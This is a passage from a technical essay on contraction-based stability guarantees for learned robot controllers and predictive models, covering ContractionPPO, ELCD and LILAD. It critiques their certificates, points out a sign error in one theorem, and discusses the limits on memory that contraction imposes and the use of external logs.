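| Walk and turn | 0.023 | 0.037 | 0.055 | 0.050 |

The normalized policy had the largest error on every command, and for walking and turning together it scored slightly worse than standing still would have. Some of this error may come from the body's normal sway, and each test lasted only five seconds. The policy also moved the joints least and used the least energy, so it may have been smoother partly because it moved less.

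The results depended heavily on the strength of the constraint, which Shin and colleagues set by multiplying the normalized final layer by a coefficient. The motion was jittery at 1.0, the policy worked best at 0.2, and it failed to learn at 0.1.

### A robot trained to contract

*ContractionPPO* (Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty to reinforcement learning when a four-legged robot's motion fails to contract. A second neural network learns the contraction metric during training. The main task was to hold a handstand on a moving platform without leaving a circle of radius 0.8 metres.

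In the paper's table, the failure rates over 2,500 episodes are 0% for ContractionPPO, 20% for the adaptive method RMA, and 99% for ContractionPPO's reinforcement-learning algorithm without the penalty. The paper's text gives 10%, 38% and 89% instead. ContractionPPO clearly failed least often in both versions. On the real robot, it also stayed within the circle in winds of up to 9.6 metres per second, although it had not been trained in such winds.

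Zinage and colleagues report no loss of performance, but this task suits contraction unusually well because the robot has only one place to return to. A task with two equally good places to stand would be a harder test.

The mathematical certificate is much weaker than the experimental evidence. It covers only the region explored in training and assumes that the robot stays there. The theorem also has a sign error. It subtracts the required contraction rate α from a sum of non-negative terms and certifies the system if the result is negative, but by the paper's own definitions α should be added. As written, the theorem would certify ẋ = x, whose trajectories move apart exponentially, for any α above 2. With the correct sign, the total can never be negative, so the theorem certifies nothing. The handstand results don't depend on the theorem, but they are experimental evidence rather than a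 proof.

### What the worst case rules out

Most certificates give sufficient but not necessary conditions, so they exclude some systems that would have worked. This is called conservatism, and part of it comes from having to cover every case the designer considers possible.

For example, suppose a robot's error follows x → (1 + a − k)x, where k is the strength of its correction and a is an unknown drift between 0 and 0.5. If the error must shrink by at least 10% per step for every possible a, then k must be at least 0.6. If a is actually always 0, a correction of 0.2 would shrink the error by 20% per step with a third of the effort, but it can't be certified because the error would grow if a were 0.5.

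The choice of metric can also exclude good behaviour. Jaffe, Davydov and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Neural Contracting Dynamics*, give the example

$$\dot{x} = -x + 4y, \qquad \dot{y} = -y.$$

From x = 0, y = 1, the state moves out to about x = 1.47 before it returns to zero. The system is stable, but a model whose ordinary distance to zero must shrink from the start can't reproduce this path. Measuring y in units a quarter as large changes the 4 to a 1, and the system then contracts in the distance defined by the new units.

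Their method, Extended Linearized Contracting Dynamics (ELCD), learns such a change of coordinates together with the motion, and guarantees that the finished model contracts to a single resting point. ELCD reproduced recorded motions better than three other stability-constrained methods on all eight datasets. Its average error on two-dimensional handwriting was 0.12, compared with 0.37 for the next best method, but on an eight-link pendulum the difference was only 0.44 to 0.45. Jaffe and colleagues didn't test an unconstrained network, so their results show which of these constraints reduces accuracy least but can't tell us how much accuracy is lost by requiring stability at all.

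A stability constraint can be dangerous in a predictive model. *LILAD* (Jena, Li and Xie, 2025) scales down a model's predictions wherever necessary so that every predicted trajectory converges, and it assumes that the real system converges too. If the real error instead grows by 10% per step while the constraint forces the model to predict a 10% fall, an error of 1 grows to 2.6 after ten steps, but the model predicts 0.35. A planner that relies on this model would treat a failing system as one that is recovering.

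### Getting memory and flexibility back

Developers can require contraction only in a region around desirable states instead of everywhere. This excludes fewer useful systems, but developers then need a separate proof that the state stays inside that region. For example, Bullo and colleagues describe a neural circuit that, under certain conditions, never increases the distance between any two trajectories and contracts near its solution.

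Several such regions can store a past warning or commitment, just as the earlier two-region rule preserved the sign of its initial state. A resting state's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (2023) notes that two basins can store one bit indefinitely, but that the training signal vanishes over long periods. Small changes to an early state fade within a basin, so gradient descent gets almost no information about how they would affect a much later outcome, which makes the memory hard to retrain.

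It is also hard to check. *Basins of Attraction to Multiple Fixed Points in Discrete-time Hysteresis Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a network of N two-valued units has 2ᴺ starting states, which is over a billion for 30 units. Such networks can also have spurious memories, which are resting states that nobody intended to store, and a safety module could settle into one and stay there.

A learned metric excludes fewer systems than a fixed one. In the ContractionPPO experiments, replacing the learned metric with ordinary distance raised the failure rate to 100%. But a guarantee in a learned metric can allow large temporary errors in ordinary units, such as the detour above. Developers also have to verify contraction between the training samples, unless the design enforces it everywhere, as ELCD does. A globally contracting system can't store a bit under any metric, because the two copies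 of the latch would still converge.

A system can keep its state contracting and store the warning in external memory. In the allergy example, software could write "penicillin allergy" to a log and include it with every new message. The warning state might follow x → 0.9x + 0.1u. While the log entry exists, u = 1, so x stays near 1 and still recovers from shocks. Transformers do something similar by rereading earlier text, up to a limit. For Song's forecasting task with α = 2, doubling the number of past inputs a model can read reduces the error from the missing history about eightfold.

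The contraction proof covers only the state's behavior under a given log. The state and the log together don't contract, since two systems with different logs can remain different forever. If an attacker deletes the allergy entry, the warning state converges to 0 as reliably as it had stayed at 1, so the developers also have to control who can change the log.
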